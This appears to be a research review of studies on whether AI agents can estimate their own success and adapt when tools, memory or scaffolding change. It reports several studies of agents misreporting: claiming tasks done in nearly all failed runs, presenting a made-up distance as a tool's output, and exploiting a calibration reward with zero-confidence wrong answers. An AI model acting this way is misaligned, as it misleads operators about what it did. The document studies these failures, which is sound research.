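Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, also found little sign of self-knowledge. They trained Llama3-70B to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to predict whether Llama would answer correctly, was right 78.2% of the time. But Llama answered about 78% of such questions correctly, so always predicting success would have scored about as well. The two accuracy figures alone therefore can't show how much either model knew about Llama's abilities.

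Models may have some self-knowledge that their stated estimates don't reveal. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the internal activity of either that model or another one as it read the question. The two sources usually worked about equally well, but the models mostly got the same questions right and wrong, which could hide any advantage of using a model's own activity. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activity was about 5% better at predicting its success when the questions were factual, but no better when they were mathematical. This may be because models differ in which facts they have stored, while a hard calculation is hard for most of them.

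*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested whether 15 models could predict features of their own answers. In one test, a model received four exam questions with their answers and ranked them by how difficult it would find them. The true ranking put questions the model got right ahead of those it got wrong, and ordered each group from shortest attempt to longest. Large models ordered about 70% of the pairs correctly and smaller ones about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Reasoning models did no better than the others (68.3% against 68.7%).

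The models were worse at predicting what they would say than at ranking exam questions. When Ezra and colleagues asked which words would appear in a model's own list of associations, the best model was right 63% of the time. Ranking exam questions may have been easier because a general sense of difficulty helps, while there is no similar guide to which five words a particular model will choose.

Asking a model about itself can also bias its prediction. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted they would behave less harmfully and score higher on the ability test than AI agents in general would. They made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that an operator might get a less inflated estimate by asking how a typical agent would do.

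### When models set their own limits

Two experiments by Sahil Kale and Vijaykant Nadadur let models decide for themselves what counts as feasible. In *Line of Duty* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025), five models each invented hundreds of tasks that they considered possible or impossible for them. Each model later attempted 800 of its own tasks and could declare any of them infeasible. A match counted only if the model kept to its original label and, for an impossible task, gave the same reason. The best results were 80%, so even the most consistent models changed their answer or their reason on a fifth of the tasks. (The abstract puts the uncertainty at more than 80%, but the paper's own results support about 20%.)

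All five models were more likely to overestimate than underestimate themselves on tasks near the limits of their expertise or computing ability. Overestimating here means calling a task feasible when inventing it and infeasible when it is time to do it. Comparing the two answers measures consistency, not accuracy, since a model could be wrong both times.

*Mirage of Mastery* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025) had four models write science, technology, engineering and medical problems that they were confident they could solve. A program then replaced technical terms, translated the instructions into another language and changed the numbers by about 15%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declared 46% of the altered problems infeasible, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each declared 79% infeasible.

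Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models' confidence came from memorised problems. Another possible explanation is that the changes made some problems impossible. For example, if a triangle's angles are changed by 15%, they may no longer add up to 180 degrees. People checked only a tenth of the altered problems, and the set had only 34 originals per subject for each model. The experiment does show that a model's claim that it can solve a problem may not hold for a version that looks nearly the same.

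### What an operator can do with an estimate

An operator can use these estimates to roughly order the tasks to attempt, or to pick out a few for a person to look at first. At an AUROC of about 0.6, the order is better than random, but many tasks will be misplaced.

To decide whether to attempt a task, an agent needs the actual probability of success, and its estimates can be badly misleading. Suppose a completed task is worth $10 and a failed attempt costs $10. GPT predicted a 73% success rate after its work, which would mean an average gain of $4.60 per attempt. Its real success rate was 35%, which would mean an average loss of $3 per attempt.

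Agents also mispredict the resources that a task will take. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), eight models estimated their token use on 500 software tasks. Their estimates were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had newer agents, including GPT-6 Astra, predict how long tasks would take them, and most of the guesses were too high. An operator therefore can't correct all of an agent's forecasts on the assumption that they are optimistic.

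A better approach is to compare each kind of estimate with past results. If the travel company's agent estimated about an 80% chance of success for each of 200 refunds and completed 90 of them, the company should treat its next 80% estimate for a refund as 45%. This correction works even if the agent has no special knowledge of its own abilities, but it can go out of date when the agent's tools change, for example if an engineer retires the refund tool. Only experiments with changing tools can show whether the agent's own estimate would fall after such a change.

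## Experiments that change the tools or the scaffolding

To test whether an agent's estimate of its own success adjusts correctly when its tools change, researchers would have to measure the estimate and the actual success rate before and after the change. No published study appears to have done this with estimates that agents make before starting work. The closest experiment compared a model's confidence with and without tools. Other experiments changed an agent's tools and recorded its success, habits or notes.

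### Measuring staleness

Staleness is the change in predicted success minus the change in actual success:

staleness = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) − (*a*₂ − *a*₁)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the agent's mean predicted success rates before and after the change, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are its actual success rates. This is just a convenient calculation, not a published measure. It equals the change in overconfidence, so it excludes the overconfidence that most agents already have before the change.

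Suppose the travel company's agent predicts a 70% chance of success both before and after a change.

| Change | Actual success | Overconfidence | Staleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund tool becomes less reliable | 60% → 35% | 10 → 35 points | +25 points |
| The company adds a better flight search | 60% → 85% | 10 → −15 points | −25 points |

In the first case, the agent will take on more tasks that fail. In the second, it will be too cautious. If it attempts only tasks that it thinks have more than a 75% chance of success, it will decline tasks that it could now complete 85% of the time.

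Zero staleness means only that the estimate changed by the same amount as the success rate. If the agent had lowered its estimate to 45% in the first case, it would still be 10 points overconfident. Averaging can also hide staleness. If refunds become 40 points less likely to succeed and bookings 40 points more likely, but the agent's estimates stay the same, staleness is +40 for refunds, −40 for bookings, and zero for an equal mix of the two.

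When an agent fails after a change, the cause may be a *stale skill*, a habit from training that suited the old tools, or a *stale memory*, such as a saved note that was right when the agent wrote it. Either can occur without a *stale self-estimate*, which is a prediction of success that no longer matches how often the agent succeeds. For example, an agent may write calls in an outdated format but correctly predict that they will fail, so its skill is stale but its estimate is good. The reverse happens when an agent has mastered a new refund tool but still predicts its old success rate. Most experiments measure skill or memory, so they can show when an agent should have changed its estimate but not whether it did.

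### Confidence with and without tools

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, January 2026) compared three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. The first answered questions without tools, and the second had a prompt that let it use one. The third was also trained to use the tool better through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a program that runs code for mathematics questions.

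The model stated its confidence after answering. To compare all three versions on the same questions, Xuan and colleagues averaged this confidence over the questions that all three got wrong. Each cell below gives the results without a tool, with a prompt, and with training.

| Questions | Tool | Accuracy (%) | Confidence in wrong answers (%) | Rough overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
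| NQ | search | 15.5 / 34.3 / 43.1 | 87.9 / 90.1 / 94.8 | 72 / 56 / 52 |
| HotpotQA | search | 18.7 / 22.4 / 27.4 | 85.9 / 91.1 / 96.7 | 67 / 69 / 69 |
| AIME 2024 | code | 12.2 / 4.4 / 18.2 | 96.8 / 91.5 / 86.8 | 85 / 87 / 69 |
| AIME 2025 | code | 15.7 / 5.8 / 19.8 | 96.8 / 90.4 / 87.9 | 81 / 85 / 68 |
| MATH-500 | code | 63.4 / 48.6 / 77.0 | 97.1 / 91.3 / 89.0 | 34 / 43 / 12 |

Xuan and colleagues found that a model was more confident in its wrong answers when it used search, and less confident when it ran code. They attribute the difference to the tools' output, since a search nearly always returns something, even if it doesn't answer the question, while faulty code often produces an error message. But the model used search only for facts and code only for mathematics, so the subject may explain part of the difference.

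Overconfidence also depends on accuracy, so confidence in wrong answers isn't enough to measure it. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of overconfidence, calculated by subtracting accuracy from confidence and assuming the model was as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones. For the trained versions, the estimates are within about three points of the calibration errors in the paper.

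By this measure, training with search reduced overconfidence on NQ by about 20 points, because accuracy rose much more than confidence did. Prompting the model to run code increased overconfidence, because confidence fell by about 5 or 6 points while accuracy fell by 8 to 15. The model's confidence changed with the tools, but by less than its accuracy did.

Another test in the paper comes closer to a before-and-after comparison, because it kept the trained agents the same and changed only the search tool. The agents answered 1,000 factual questions, first with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and then with live web search. The smallest agent's accuracy rose from 34.8% to 76.2%. Judging by the published calibration errors, its average confidence was about 96% with the old tool and at least 97% with the new one, so its staleness was nearly −40 points. Its confidence became better calibrated because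 the new tool made its answers more accurate.

An agent built on a different model, Qwen3-4B, responded more. Its accuracy rose from 42.2% to 85.3% and its confidence from about 71% to at least 99%, which gives a staleness of about −15. These confidence figures assume that the agents were overconfident at every level of confidence. Both agents saw the search results before stating their confidence, so neither result shows what they would have predicted from a description of the new tool.

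Xuan and colleagues also trained agents to state more accurate confidence. A simple reward gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. But right and wrong answers both score zero when the stated confidence is zero, so an agent can avoid penalties by giving wrong answers with zero confidence. With this reward, the 3B agent's calibration error on NQ fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%.

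Their alternative gives every right answer at least one point, with a bonus for confidence, and every wrong answer at most zero, with a penalty for confidence. With this scheme, the calibration error fell to 0.303 and accuracy rose slightly, to 45.5%. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.70, so the agent also got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Xuan and colleagues didn't test whether such an agent would lower its confidence if it lost the search tool.

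### When the catalogue grows

Ke and colleagues tested a growing scaffold in EvoHarnessBench, published in September 2026. They took 802 existing tasks and released the tools, written procedures ("skills") and specialist helper agents for them in three to six stages, starting with those that most tasks used. They added each task at the first stage where everything it needed was available, and never removed or altered anything afterwards.

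Agents still got worse at old tasks. Performance fell by 13.8% as the skills accumulated, about the same as the 12.1% fall from adding tools. It fell by 46.4% as helper agents accumulated. In that version, a lead agent with no tools of its own had to choose the right helpers and coordinate them, which may explain why adding helpers lowered performance so much more.

A larger catalogue could also help. On 454 tasks in simulated company software, an agent built on GPT-5 completed 26.0% when it saw only the tools labelled as necessary for each task, and 30.2% when it saw the full catalogue, though it then used nearly three times as many tokens. This is consistent with the decline on old tasks, which came from comparing smaller and larger catalogues rather than the bare minimum and the full catalogue. Extra tools may give the agent other ways to do a task or check its work. On a second set of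 63 tasks, the full catalogue made almost no difference (12.2% against 11.6%).

An agent given ten new tools therefore can't tell from the tool list alone whether to raise or lower its estimate. It would need results from similar tasks attempted with the larger set of tools.

Ke and colleagues also let agents save memories between stages. The best memory method raised the pass rate on the company tasks from 30.2% to 38.6%. To test whether memories from narrower catalogues caused trouble, the researchers gave another agent the full catalogue from the start, and it did no better (37.9%). Staged growth therefore did little harm to the memories, despite the researchers' warning that old memories can misdirect an agent. But the experiment never removed or altered a tool, so old memories could become incomplete without becoming false.

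### Habits from training

Training can lead an agent to favor tools it already knows. *ToolAnchor* (2026) added three image tools to Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent trained for text-based research, and to two general-purpose models. On 100 test questions, the general-purpose models readily used the new tools, while Tongyi relied mostly on its old ones, even though the new tools added to what it could do.

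Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, tested agents under *interface drift*, where the old tool calls stop working and new ones do the same things. They used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household jobs such as cleaning a knife and putting it in a drawer. During training, the agent moved around with a tool called Go. In the hardest test, it had to use a tool called ReceptacleControl instead and set an "action" field to "navigate_to". The prompt described the new tools.

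The researchers trained agents with three kinds of scaffolding. The sparse version gave a one-line description of each tool. The middle version also listed the tools that could work at each step. The rich version added full descriptions, including preconditions, and a reminder of what the agent was carrying. These are the results for a 7B model:

| Scaffolding | Calls in an invalid format after the change | Fall in success rate |
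|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 81.2% | 47.8 points |
| Middle | 75.1% | 45.2 points |
| Rich | 4.3% | 17.3 points |

With sparse scaffolding, the agent often invented calls that belonged to neither format, such as "GoTo". With another training method, the agent with sparse scaffolding succeeded only 2.7% of the time after the change, which was worse than the 13.5% success rate of the same model without any of this training.

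The agent with rich scaffolding nearly always got the format right, but 34.9% of its well-formed calls couldn't work in the current situation, for example because a precondition was false. Software that translates old calls into the new format could repair many of the errors made by the agent with sparse scaffolding, but not these infeasible calls.

Adding the rich scaffolding only after training was much less effective than using it throughout. For the 7B model with one training method, success was 22.5 points lower. When Kim and colleagues briefly trained a 3B agent further with the rich scaffolding, its success rose from 67.6% to 75.9%, still 6.2 points below an agent trained with it from the beginning.

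They also repeated the change of format in a simulated online shop, where one agent with sparse scaffolding fell from 54.7% to 33.5%. All the trained models were small, and larger ones may adapt better. The middle and rich versions also took their list of workable tools directly from the simulator, which holds the true state of the world, and a company may have no equivalent source.

### Memories of tools that have changed

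In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested how agents use their own past successes after a tool has silently changed. In one case, an agent scheduled a meeting by listing people in a field called "attendees". The calendar service then renamed the field "guests". It still accepted requests with the old name but ignored that field, so it created a meeting with no participants.

Six models performed similar pairs of tasks in a simulated calendar, task list and mail service. Some agents had completed an earlier task with the current version of the tool, some with a different version, and some had no earlier task. The agents could always search the documentation, but one version of it was incomplete. It gave the range of a value but not its meaning, such as a priority from 1 to 4 with no indication of which end was highest.

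| Documentation | Success without experience | With valid experience | With outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

Agents with outdated experience did much worse than agents with none. Agents without experience often searched the documentation, but at most 6% of those with experience, valid or outdated, did so before their first change to the stored data. One agent noticed that a field had disappeared from the tool's current definition but used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

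When the documentation was complete, the agent reported that the task was done at the end of 347 of the 348 failed runs with outdated experience. If those reports count as predictions of 100% success, predicted success hardly changed while actual success fell by 51 to 74 points. This is strong evidence that the agents' beliefs were out of date, but the reports came after the work and were not probabilities. An agent might have been less certain if asked for a probability beforehand.

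On tasks that required information from the earlier task, outdated experience lowered success by 53 points when it was kept in the conversation and by 20 to 30 points when it was kept in notes or saved scripts. Success with the changed tool also fell with more experience, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten.

Xu and colleagues tried several remedies, starting from a success rate of 46% with complete documentation and 23% with incomplete documentation.

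| Remedy | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction next to the request to check the documentation | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to read back the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

When the documentation was complete, telling agents that the service had been updated raised their success rate to only 50%. Putting the instruction to check the documentation in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start) lowered it to 29%. The agents followed this instruction on the first task but rarely on the second.

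Reading back the result was the only remedy that helped much when the documentation was incomplete. Tasks that used it took more than twice as many model calls as tasks where the agent had valid experience. The agent also finds the mistake only after it has acted, which is fine for a calendar entry but may be too late for a payment.

Results also depend on how researchers supply the experience. When Xu and colleagues wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step that checked the result, agents copied the check and success rose to 88%. An experiment that gives agents a tidy history could therefore greatly underestimate the harm from their own outdated experience.

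### Whether agents revise what they have learned

Agents may recover when they notice that their notes are wrong. Huang, Guo and colleagues tested this in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (November 2026) with ReScopeBench, a benchmark of 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications. During the tasks, 26 unannounced changes moved resources, altered rules, withdrew permissions or made tools stop working as before. Agents could do only a limited amount of searching, so they couldn't rediscover everything each time.

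Right after the first task affected by a change, the best of 20 models, Gemini 4 Argon, had correctly recorded only 37.6% of the required updates. To see whether models were failing to revise old knowledge or had never had it, Huang and colleagues looked at 487 cases in which a model's notes had been correct before the change. Over the first four affected tasks, the share of replacement facts that appeared in the notes rose from 21% to 65%, while the share of still-true facts stayed around 90%. The models were slow to replace outdated facts, but some of the delay was unavoidable because not every task revealed the new facts.

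Even so, saved experience helped a lot overall. Gemini 4 Argon scored 81.1 with it and 25.9 without it. On the first task after each change, its average score with experience was 50.4. Xu and colleagues found that outdated experience was worse than none, but their agents could easily look up the current interface and got no warning when they used the old one. In ReScopeBench, starting again took a lot of effort, much of the old experience was still valid, and tool responses could reveal the changes.

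Recovery also varied with the type of change. By the fourth affected task, the benefit of experience had almost returned to its earlier level when resources or their locations had changed, but it was still 8.7 points lower when tools had changed. These comparisons involve different applications, so the type of change may not fully explain the difference.

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could use what they already knew to work out what had changed. The researchers gave 28 tools meaningless names, so an agent had to try each tool to learn its function. Each episode had five tasks, and between tasks seven of the names switched to different tools.

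Models completed 93% of episodes with ordinary names, but only 3% with scrambled names, switching names, random failures and tight time limits combined. Most of the decline came from scrambling the names rather than from outdated knowledge, since scrambling alone reduced completion to 32% and switching the names during the episode reduced it further, to 23%.

The strongest models could handle switching names, but they needed many more actions to do so. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode with or without the switches, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 100% to 90%. In the episodes they completed, the switches added about 78 actions for Claude Sonnet 5 and 72 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or nearly 20 per switch.

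The agent could have used a much more efficient method. Suppose it calls the name that used to read files, but that name now lists a folder. The agent would next try the name that used to list folders, and repeat this until it found the tool that reads files. Because the seven names always moved in a loop, an agent with a complete, current map could find any moved tool in at most six extra calls. Toh and colleagues calculate that this would take an average of 4.25 extra calls per task.

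The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because by the end of the first task they had successfully used only about 21 or 22 of the 28 tools, so they couldn't always have followed the loop. Real updates are also unlikely to move names around in a loop. But the result suggests that an agent can recover from a change by searching widely, even if it doesn't reason well about what has changed.

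Saving notes about the tools reduced calls to outdated names from 3.67 to 2.05 per task for Qwen 3.6 27B but increased them from 2.38 to 2.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The notes helped only if the agent kept them up to date.

### Updating an old capability model

A company could also keep its own description of what its agent can do and revise the description after each change. Retesting everything would take a lot of work, so *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) presents a method for finding and testing only the parts that may have changed.

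In their example, a rover used to need a half-charged battery to collect rock samples, but after an update it needs a full one. Mission planners who rely on the old description will schedule samples that the rover can't collect. The description is written in STRIPS, and the method updates it in two steps.

1. Compare a few observations of the updated agent with the old description, and mark every precondition or effect that may have changed.
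2. Ask the agent, through a simulator, what would happen if it took a particular action in a particular state. Use the answers to correct the marked entries.

Lost abilities are harder to detect than new ones. An agent with a new ability does something that the old description of its abilities rules out, but a record of successful actions doesn't include the actions that an agent can no longer take. Nayyar and colleagues detect lost abilities by observing an agent that always takes the shortest possible route to its goal. If the old description allows a shorter route, the agent must have lost the ability to use it.

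They tested the method on six standard planning problems, using one observed sequence of ten actions for each. In the largest, a version of the rover problem, half of the 402 entries in the description had changed. The method needed an average of 61 queries, compared with 316 for a method that learned the description from scratch to the same accuracy. In the smallest problem, it needed 6.5 queries instead of 15.

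Full relearning eventually produced a completely accurate description, while partial relearning could miss any change that the observations didn't reveal. Partial relearning was still at least 70% accurate in five of the six problems when more than half the entries had changed. Nayyar and colleagues leave open how much change would make full relearning the better choice.

Their method also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. But a language model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a company would have to repeat each test to estimate a success rate. Suppose the travel company has ten kinds of task and tests each one 50 times, or 500 runs in total. If a new refund tool affects two kinds of task, the company could rerun just the 100 tests for those two.

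It should also run a few tests of each of the other eight, because the effects of a change can spread, as in EvoHarnessBench. Ten runs each would bring the total to 180, still far fewer than 500. Ten runs would reveal a collapse in success but could easily miss a small decline.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers already have most of what they need to measure stale self-estimates. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) has successive versions of an agent's tools, but it measures success, whether the agent received the right tools, and how directly it finished the task. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five parts of the scaffolding, including tools, memory and planning instructions. Researchers could use either experiment to measure staleness by also asking agents to estimate their chance of success before each task.

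The experiment should keep the model fixed and change the scaffolding in ways that make some tasks easier, some harder and some impossible. It should also include tasks that the change doesn't affect, to check that agents don't simply lower every estimate when they see something new. Each task needs its own score because an average can hide large differences between tasks. In *EvoTER* (2026), removing a robot agent's planning tools reduced its average success rate from 92% to 40%. It could no longer sort bottles for recycling, but it still stirred vegetables successfully 20% of the time. Without the model that turned images and instructions into movements, it sorted bottles successfully 80% of the time but never stirred the vegetables successfully.

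Before each task, one copy of the agent would estimate its chance of success and another would do the work, so that the question couldn't change how the agent approached the task. Both copies should have the same prompt, tools and memory. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers to a short question may not reflect its behaviour inside a scaffold, where its input is much longer and more complicated.

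The researchers should also ask for the estimate in the same way throughout. Li and colleagues tried asking alongside each tool call, within the agent's text, and in a separate call to the model. If the researchers changed both the tools and the way of asking, they couldn't tell which had changed the estimate.

To find the cause of any stale estimates, the experiment could compare three groups of agents after the change: those with no earlier experience, those with experience of the new scaffolding, and those with experience of the old scaffolding. If only the last group's estimates are stale, the likely cause is outdated memories. If the agents with no experience also give estimates that fit the old scaffolding, the cause is more likely the model or how it reads the tool list. The agents should gain the experience themselves, because Xu and colleagues found that written histories can hide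 the problem.

Each group should face changes that appear in the tool list, changes that someone announces, and silent changes. An agent cannot be expected to lower its estimate after a silent change until it has seen evidence of the change, so in that case the researchers should ask for the estimate again after the first informative tool response.

The experiment would need many attempts. If success falls from 60% to 35%, with 100 independent attempts before the change and 100 after, the 95% margin of error on the fall is about 13 points. That is enough to detect a staleness of 25 points, but reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 700 attempts on each side. The travel company could start smaller by recording an estimate before every refund and comparing the results before and after its tools next change.

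## Training agents to recognise limits and act on them

An agent with an up-to-date estimate of its own success may not act on it. In the earlier experiments, some agents described a missing tool or an impossible request and then carried on anyway. Three studies from 2026 measured this gap between judgement and action in the simpler decision of whether to call a tool or answer without one. That decision is relevant to feasibility because an agent that can't tell whether a task needs a tool also can't tell whether losing the tool makes the task impossible.

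### Reading the need for a tool from inside the model

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark of 2,700 tasks at three levels of difficulty. Without tools, models can usually do the easy tasks, such as multiplying 235 by 48, but almost never the hard ones, such as giving a fact about an invented place. The right tool is always available, so the model only has to decide whether to use it.

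The six Qwen and Llama models called tools far too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling the models that tools were expensive reduced calls on easy and hard tasks alike, and accuracy on the hard ones fell by 11.1 points on average. Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool helped on some easy tasks. But with this prompt, Llama-3.1-8B described tool calls without making them, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

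Sun and colleagues then tested whether they could predict from the models' internal activity when a tool is necessary. They had each model attempt the tasks without tools, and labelled a tool as necessary wherever the model failed. They trained a simple classifier to predict these labels from the model's activity after it had read a task but before it had written anything. On new tasks, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 across models. It was at least 0.83 within each level of difficulty, so the classifier was doing more than separating easy tasks from hard ones.

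To use this signal, they started the model's reply with a sentence saying either that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool, whichever the classifier predicted. Tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples did not consistently reduce calls.

The paper's title claims more than this evidence shows. A classifier can detect cues such as very long numbers or an unfamiliar name, which a model must represent just to read the question. The model may never have used this information to judge its own ability.

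### The same question, different needs

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test of whether a model needs a tool. Four small models answered each question ten times without tools, and a model was counted as needing a tool for a question if it answered wrongly even once. By this test, Qwen3-8B needed a calculator for 14.5% of 4,000 arithmetic problems, while Llama-3.2-3B needed one for 52.1%. Replacing one model with the other would therefore change which tasks need the calculator, even if the tool list stayed the same.

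The researchers then offered each model a calculator for the arithmetic and a search engine for 817 factual questions.

| Model | Arithmetic: needed the tool, didn't call | Arithmetic: called without need | Arithmetic: all errors | Factual: all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% | 30.8% |
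| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% | 32.8% |

A general instruction to use fewer tools would help Qwen3-8B with arithmetic and harm both Llama models. It could also harm Qwen3-8B on factual questions, where it missed needed tool calls more often than it made unnecessary ones.

To find where the errors arose, Cheng and colleagues trained one classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed the tool, and another to predict whether it was about to call it. In the last layers, just before the reply begins, the two classifiers relied on almost unrelated patterns. In most of the errors, the first classifier correctly identified whether the model needed the tool, but the model did the opposite, which the researchers call a knowing-doing gap.

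They then forced two of the models to follow the first classifier. On new arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B's errors fell from 41.6% to 9.4% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 37.8% to 14.8%. On factual questions, Qwen3-8B's errors fell from 30.5% to 19.9% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 28.7% to 15.9%.

Much of Qwen3-8B's improvement could have come without any self-knowledge. It needed the calculator for so few problems that removing the calculator would have reduced its errors to about 14.5%. Removing the search engine would have left errors on about 26% of the factual questions, which isn't much worse than the classifier's 19.9%. The result for Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic is more convincing, because that model needed the calculator for about 41% of the problems, so always calling it or never calling it would have done much worse.

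Because the models had to follow the classifier's decisions, the remaining errors came from the classifier. It misjudged about a fifth of the factual questions for Qwen3-8B, so both recognising the need and acting on it are still problems there.

### Scoring judgement and action together

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, asked models for their judgement instead of reading it from their activity. They gave 18 models 1,076 tasks. Some tasks needed tools, some didn't, and some combined steps that did with steps that didn't. In one test, the model was asked to list the tools a task needed without attempting it. In the other, the model did the task and the researchers recorded which tools it used.

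Each list gets a score equal to the number of tools it shares with the correct list, divided by the number that appear on either. If a refund needs the look-up and refund tools, and the agent also searches for flights, it scores 2/3. If a task needs no tools, the score is 1 for using none and 0 for using any. With *K* as the average score for knowing and *A* as the average for acting, the joint score is their harmonic mean:

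2*KA* / (*K* + *A*)

This stays closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would, so a model can't make up for poor action with good judgement. These are some of the results on the 398 tasks that were supposed to need no tools:

| Model | Knowing | Acting | Joint score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.2 | 58.5 | 72.2 | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.1 | 32.7 | 44.2 | 86.7% |
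| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.7 | 41.3 | 38.8 | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 44.7 | 14.5 | 21.8 | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 13.3 | 18.6 | 15.5 | 96.0% |

GPT-5 correctly said that it needed no tools for 94% of these tasks, but it used at least one in about 41% of them. On the tasks that did need tools, every model scored above 96 for knowing, while scores for acting ranged from 56 to 97. Reasoning helped to close this gap. It raised Qwen3-235B's score for acting from 57 to 97, while its score for knowing stayed at about 98.

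The last column of the table makes the joint score hard to interpret. Claude and Qwen3-Max used tools on most of the tasks that supposedly didn't need them, and passed far more of those tasks than GPT-5 did. Some of these calls may have been useful, for example to check an answer. The benchmark also uses the same labels for every model, although some models may need tools for tasks that others can do unaided. Li and colleagues expect newer models to manage some of the tasks that now require tools, which would make the labels for those tasks out of date.

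### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested whether training can improve the judgement itself. They asked models questions about their own behaviour that could be checked by running the model. For some questions, the model estimated how likely it was to answer a problem correctly before attempting it. For others, it predicted whether a change to the prompt would change its answer. To check these predictions, the researchers sampled several answers to the original prompt and several to the altered one, and compared the most common answer to each.

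Even strong models got simple cases wrong. In one, a misleading addition to a maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine out of ten attempts. When asked separately, GPT-5.5 predicted that its answer would stay the same.

Training uses these measurements to calculate the reward. A correct yes-or-no prediction earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. A predicted rate earns more the closer it is to the measured rate. Replies in the right format earn another half point.

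Raw scores can be misleading, because a model whose answer changes in only 5% of cases can score 95% by always predicting no change. The researchers therefore measured how much better each model did than a simple rule like this. By that measure, reinforcement learning on a mixture of question types improved Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on problem sets excluded from training, though the gains varied a lot between question types. Training this way on one type often helped with others, but gains from fine-tuning a model to copy the correct replies did not carry over reliably.

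They also trained models to predict how longer conversations, including some with simulated tools, would turn out. This improved two of the models on the original short questions but made Qwen3-8B worse. None of the test questions involved using tools, so the study doesn't show that a trained model could predict its success as an agent.

Zeng, Assis and Wang don't call the improvement introspection, because a model with private access to its own workings should predict its own behaviour better than another model can. After training, Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. One pair of models showed an advantage for self-prediction on one type of question, but the pattern wasn't consistent. Blandfort and Pawar similarly found that models' predictions about themselves were no better than their predictions about AI agents in general.

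The source of a model's estimates can matter even to an operator who only wants them to be accurate. If the model relies on general knowledge of how models behave, its estimates won't necessarily change when its own abilities do.

### Training agents for an environment that changes

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to look up places in Beijing and then changed its tools, its requests or the results it received. They compared imitation training, in which a 7B model copied examples of successful work, with reinforcement learning, in which the same model tried the tasks itself and earned rewards for correct answers.

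The tests had four tiers: perception, such as reading a tool's description correctly; interaction, or responding to errors and other feedback; reasoning about how tools fit together; and what the researchers call internalisation, which includes moving to a new subject and refusing impossible tasks. The table gives one example from each tier, with a range of results where the researchers repeated the test with three different tools.

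| Change | Success after imitation | Success after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 91% |
| A tool keeps its name, but its description rules out the old use | 41–57% | 64–74% |
| An error message names a replacement tool | 49–65% | 89–90% |
| Tools depend on each other in the reverse order | 40% | 44% |
| The tools and requests concern medical care instead | 59% | 88% |

Reinforcement learning made the agent much better at following new information but didn't help much when the order of the steps changed. The scaffolding used during training also matters. Kim and colleagues found that agents trained with detailed tool descriptions coped better with a new call format.

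Neither imitation training nor reinforcement learning taught the agent to stop when a tool it needed was unavailable. In one test, a necessary tool returned a fatal error and no other tool could replace it. The original model refused to answer in 12.2% of these cases. After imitation training, it refused in at most 0.3%, and the agent trained by reinforcement learning also rarely refused.

When the distance tool failed, the imitation agent reported 10,343.2 metres as if the tool had returned it. The other agent acknowledged that the tool was unavailable, but then assumed a distance of about 10,000 metres and gave that as its answer, another case of an agent recognising an obstacle without acting on it.

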